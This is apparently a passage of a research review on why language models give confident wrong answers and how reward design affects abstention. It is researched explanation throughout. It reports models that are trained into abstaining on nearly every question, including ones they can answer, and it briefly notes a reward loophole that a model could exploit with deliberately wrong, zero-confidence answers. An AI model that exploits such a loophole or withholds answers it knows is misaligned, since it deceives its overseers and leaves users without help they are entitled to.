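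### Excess reasoning, habit or failure to notice

This result makes it unlikely that long reasoning is the main cause of the failure to abstain. Further evidence is that o1 often abstains despite its long responses, and that hallucinated answers increased when Liu and colleagues cut reasoning short without further instructions. Models may often produce long traces because they can't solve the problem and don't treat abstaining as a way to finish.

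Fan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning puts too little constraint on length, and that distillation then passes the resulting behaviour to other models. The first claim is a hypothesis, since they did not train models under different length constraints. They tested the second by finetuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of R1's responses to MiP-Formula. On GSM8K questions, the finetuned model wrote more, especially when a premise was missing, and abstained less.

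So a small amount of supervised training can pass the problem to another model without any reward. But R1 abstained on only 6% of the formulas, so if the 50 responses were typical, it failed to abstain on an unanswerable question in about 47 of them. The finetuned model could have learned this behavior directly from those responses, rather than by learning to reason for longer.

The evidence for a habit of answering is better. The detection-to-abstention study included a prompt instructing models to check for missing information before solving the problem. The table compares this prompt with two kinds of training on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions.

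| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Abstained after noticing | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 91.8% |
| With the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 89.1% |
| GRPO | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 90.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
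| With the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% | 93.4% |

The prompt alone increased abstention about as much as GRPO did. Both models noticed more gaps with the prompt, but the larger change was in how often they abstained after noticing one, which rose from about 40% to over 90%. Like the system prompt result on *AbstentionBench*, this suggests that much of the original failure came from the models' default behavior rather than an inability to abstain.

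The paper's proposed method, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to declare a question answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it. The figures near 100% partly follow from the format, which requires the model to stop as soon as it declares a question unanswerable. The method lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 4 to 5 points. Even after this training, the Qwen model failed to notice the missing premise in 27% of the unanswerable questions. These cases account for almost all its remaining failures to abstain, and acting on its doubts more often would not fix them.

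The habit of answering also extends beyond reasoning models. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model produced its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin an abstention. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models favoured answering more strongly for the answerable one about 81% of the time. But they still scored answering above abstaining on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

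Nguyen and colleagues traced this preference to a small set of components inside each model. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the preference. Moderately amplifying the later components reduced the rate of answering unanswerable questions from 0.30 to 0.20, but raised the rate of abstaining on answerable ones from 0.32 to 0.42. These models made many errors of both kinds, so a bias towards answering is only part of their problem.

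Reinforcement learning on correct answers could strengthen an existing bias, as the binary-reward argument suggests, but so could distillation. None of these trace studies compares the same model's traces before and after training with a reward for correct answers alone. Based on these studies, a combination of missed gaps and a tendency to answer by default is a more plausible main explanation than excess reasoning, but they don't establish where that tendency comes from.

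### Better confidence estimates and less abstention

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding that seems to contradict the idea that reasoning models are worse at handling uncertainty. The study compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. Each model had to answer and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. That count may need correcting because the paper's tables list identical results for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode, which suggests a copying error.

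On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1 Distill Qwen 32B were almost equally accurate, at 72% and 73%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.129 for the instruct model and 0.042 for the reasoning model. Calibration improved as the reasoning progressed. When the researchers removed alternatives and backtracking from the traces, the gap grew to 0.161.

Calibration is different from abstention. A model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated, but that doesn't determine whether 60% is enough to answer. Under a binary reward, even a perfectly calibrated model that maximized the reward would always answer, however low its confidence.

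Yoon and colleagues also required the models to answer every question and used only questions that had answers. A model with better-calibrated confidence in "Cleisthenes" as the answer to a history question may still fail to notice that a problem leaves out a dog's weight. Even on answerable questions, R1 Distill Qwen 32B could have expressed more doubt. It rarely stated a confidence below 55% on TriviaQA. On the harder NonambigQA, it got 49% of questions right, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy widened to 0.195.

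The prompt asked every model to reason about its confidence, but R1 Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely did so until the researchers added a sentence to their reasoning traces to start them off. A user who asks only for an answer may never see the confidence estimates that made these models look well calibrated.

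## Rewards that treat "I don't know" differently from an error

Researchers can measure how a reward affects abstention by training one model several times on the same questions and changing only the reward. In *KARL*, Cheng Gao and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A binary reward eliminated abstention in both models, while a reward that ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer made it common. With the second reward, Qwen also lost about half of its correct answers. Other experiments show that a heavy penalty for errors can make a model abstain on almost every question.

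### The same questions under different rewards

Gao and colleagues trained models on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a collection of factual questions. Every question has an answer, so the results concern unknown answers rather than unanswerable questions. The ternary reward gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table shows how the models responded to questions from NaturalQuestions that were not in the training set.

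| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama, supervised finetuning | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama, binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama, ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen, prompt only | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, supervised finetuning | 30.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, binary reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
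| Qwen, ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |

The binary reward affected the two models' error rates differently. Llama rarely abstained to begin with, and its accuracy improved so much that its share of wrong answers fell by 12 points. Qwen also gave more correct answers, but its share of wrong answers rose by 18.5 points. Neither model abstained at all on three other question sets, including biomedical questions.

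Supervised finetuning on the reference answers removed abstention just as completely without any reward, which is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning alone. Training that presents only definite answers as correct can apparently be enough to remove abstention, whether the model imitates those answers or is rewarded for them.

The ternary reward comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same two models on CRAG, another set of factual questions. With retrieved documents, Llama abstained on 7.7% of CRAG questions before training, 0.2% after training with a binary reward and 24.0% after training with the ternary reward. Its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6% with the ternary reward and to 60.3% with the binary one. On a difficult subset that almost no method answered correctly, the ternary-trained model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the binary-trained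 model was wrong on nearly every question.

The two studies' findings are therefore consistent on the binary reward, but they differ on how much a ternary reward reduces accuracy. The studies also used different training data and settings.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model's best guess has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns on average

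*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

The expected reward for answering is greater than zero when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%, and a penalty of 0 brings back the binary reward.

Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold too. Wei and colleagues kept the rewards of 1 and −1 and tried −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Abstention rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, as expected from the formula. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 15.8%, but correct answers also fell, from 57.7% to 50.5%.

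In *Honesty Is a Race*, Nathaniel Bottman and Alexei Oblomkov used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K to test whether the threshold predicts the outcome of a training run. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it attempted, so answering and abstaining would earn the same on average at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties on either side of this value.

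| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of 2.34) | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.88 (0.8 times) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times) | 90% | 99% or more in both runs |

The result at a penalty of 2.93 fits the prediction, even though the model's initial accuracy was below the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile. Its accuracy on the problems it attempted passed 75% within 40 steps, before it stopped saying "I don't know". At the highest penalty, accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, well short of the required 90%.

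The formula applies to each question separately, but the trained models did not follow it question by question. At the highest penalty, they abstained on every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. At the two lowest penalties, they still answered most problems on which their chance of success was below the threshold. The penalty mostly changed how willing the models were to answer in general, and did much less to make them distinguish problems worth attempting from the rest. The results come from one small model with one or two runs per penalty, so the exact tipping point is uncertain, but the contrast between 3% and 99% is hard to attribute to chance.

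### Why training can overshoot

Xujun Che and colleagues offer an explanation in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. A model has no separate control for each question, so an update that discourages answering one question also discourages answering others. If answering everything would lose points on average, the early updates push the model towards abstaining on every question, including those it can answer.

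Training also becomes less able to correct the mistake as the model answers less. If *a* is the probability of answering, the effect of the reward on the tendency to answer is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.001 when it answers 0.1% of the time. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore learns almost nothing from the questions it would get right. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its pull back towards answering shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

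Che and colleagues tested this on short factual questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to choose with its first token whether to answer or abstain. On 500 held-out questions of a kind the model usually answered correctly, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

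They then repeated the training without the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three runs. This is strong evidence that the reward signal from hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but the model began answering again after more than 6,000 steps, so some collapses are temporary.

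Gao and colleagues describe a similar "abstention trap" in their ternary runs. Early in training, most of the groups that influence abstention contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Abstaining earns the highest reward in such a group, so GRPO reinforces it. With the smallest batch size they tried, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response then earned the same reward, so learning stopped.

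Their remedy is to reward abstention only when none of the sampled responses to a question is correct. If at least one is correct, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. In the first stage of training, half the data uses the new reward and half uses the binary reward, which gives the model time to improve its answers. In the second stage, all the data uses the new reward. Llama ended with 42.7% correct answers and 40.6% abstentions, and Qwen with 26.3% and 49.5%. Both were more accurate than before training.

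When the first stage used only the binary reward, Llama still abstained on 0.0% of questions after the second stage, because it no longer produced any abstentions for the new reward to reinforce. Developers who want a model to keep abstaining may therefore need to preserve that behavior during training on correct answers, since changing the reward later may not restore it.

GRPO can also change the threshold that the penalty was meant to set, because the standard version divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has one answer and seven abstentions, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. The answer's advantage is about +2.65 if it is correct and about −2.65 if it is wrong, because the larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same proportion. The penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and training favours answering whenever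 *p* is above 50%, instead of above 90%.

This full shift occurs only when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. Che and colleagues confirmed the shift by calculation and by training a small decision rule on top of a frozen model. The shift does not affect the ternary rewards in *KARL* and *TruthRL*, because their penalty of 1 already puts the threshold at one half. It also cannot explain the near-total abstention in *Honesty Is a Race*, because Bottman and Oblomkov did not divide by the standard deviation.

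### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question during training and also state how likely its answer is to be correct. The user or the surrounding software can then discard answers whose stated likelihood is below a chosen cutoff. The model can't stop answering during training, and changing the cutoff doesn't require retraining.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Its reward is

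reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. More generally, an accurate statement earns *p*² on average, so the model also gains by finding better answers. Without the first *c*, it could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence.

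Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. The binary reward produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.37. A model that was right 63% of the time and always stated 100% confidence would have the same error. RLCR reduced the error to 0.03, with 62.1% accuracy.

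On six datasets outside the training domain, the base model's average calibration error was 0.40. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the binary reward raised it to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21, which is still large.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first stated an answering threshold in each prompt, varied it between questions and set the penalty for errors to match. The stated threshold had little effect on the trained model, which abstained too often even when errors carried no penalty. The researchers then asked the model for a confidence instead and averaged the reward over all possible thresholds, which gives the same formula as RLCR.

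The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They counted a decision as right if the model gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one. With a cutoff of 50%, their model made the right decision 78.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a version trained with a binary reward. GPT-5 scored 71.8% and o4-mini 69.8%, although both solved many more of the problems.

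The skill carried over only partly to SimpleQA's factual questions. The share of right decisions about whether to give or withhold an answer rose from 14.2% before training to 54.0%. But the trained model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 94.2% by withholding every answer. On at least 40% of the questions, it gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 50% or more.

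Wu and colleagues also found a useful confidence signal in ordinary binary-reward training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the model's reward. Using that prediction as the confidence gave the right decision on 79.7% of BeyondAIME problems, but only 23.6% of SimpleQA questions. On BeyondAIME, binary-reward training had therefore produced a good estimate of when the model would be right, but the model's answers did not reflect it.

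A confidence score has limited value when a question is unanswerable. The dog's owner can't tell from a stated confidence of 5% that the dog needs to be weighed. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for naming what is missing when it abstains.

### Differences between deployed models

Commercial models can differ in abstention as much as the experimental ones do. OpenAI's September 2025 post on hallucination includes a SimpleQA comparison similar to the one by Kalai and colleagues. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong.

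OpenAI has not published enough about its training to show that a binary reward caused o4-mini's 1% abstention rate or that a penalty for errors caused GPT-5-thinking-mini's 52%. A developer could get a similar difference by changing the supervised examples or the preference training, by adding unanswerable problems, or by instructing the model to admit uncertainty. Attributing the gap to the reward would require two versions of one model that differ only in that reward, and OpenAI has not released such a pair for these models.
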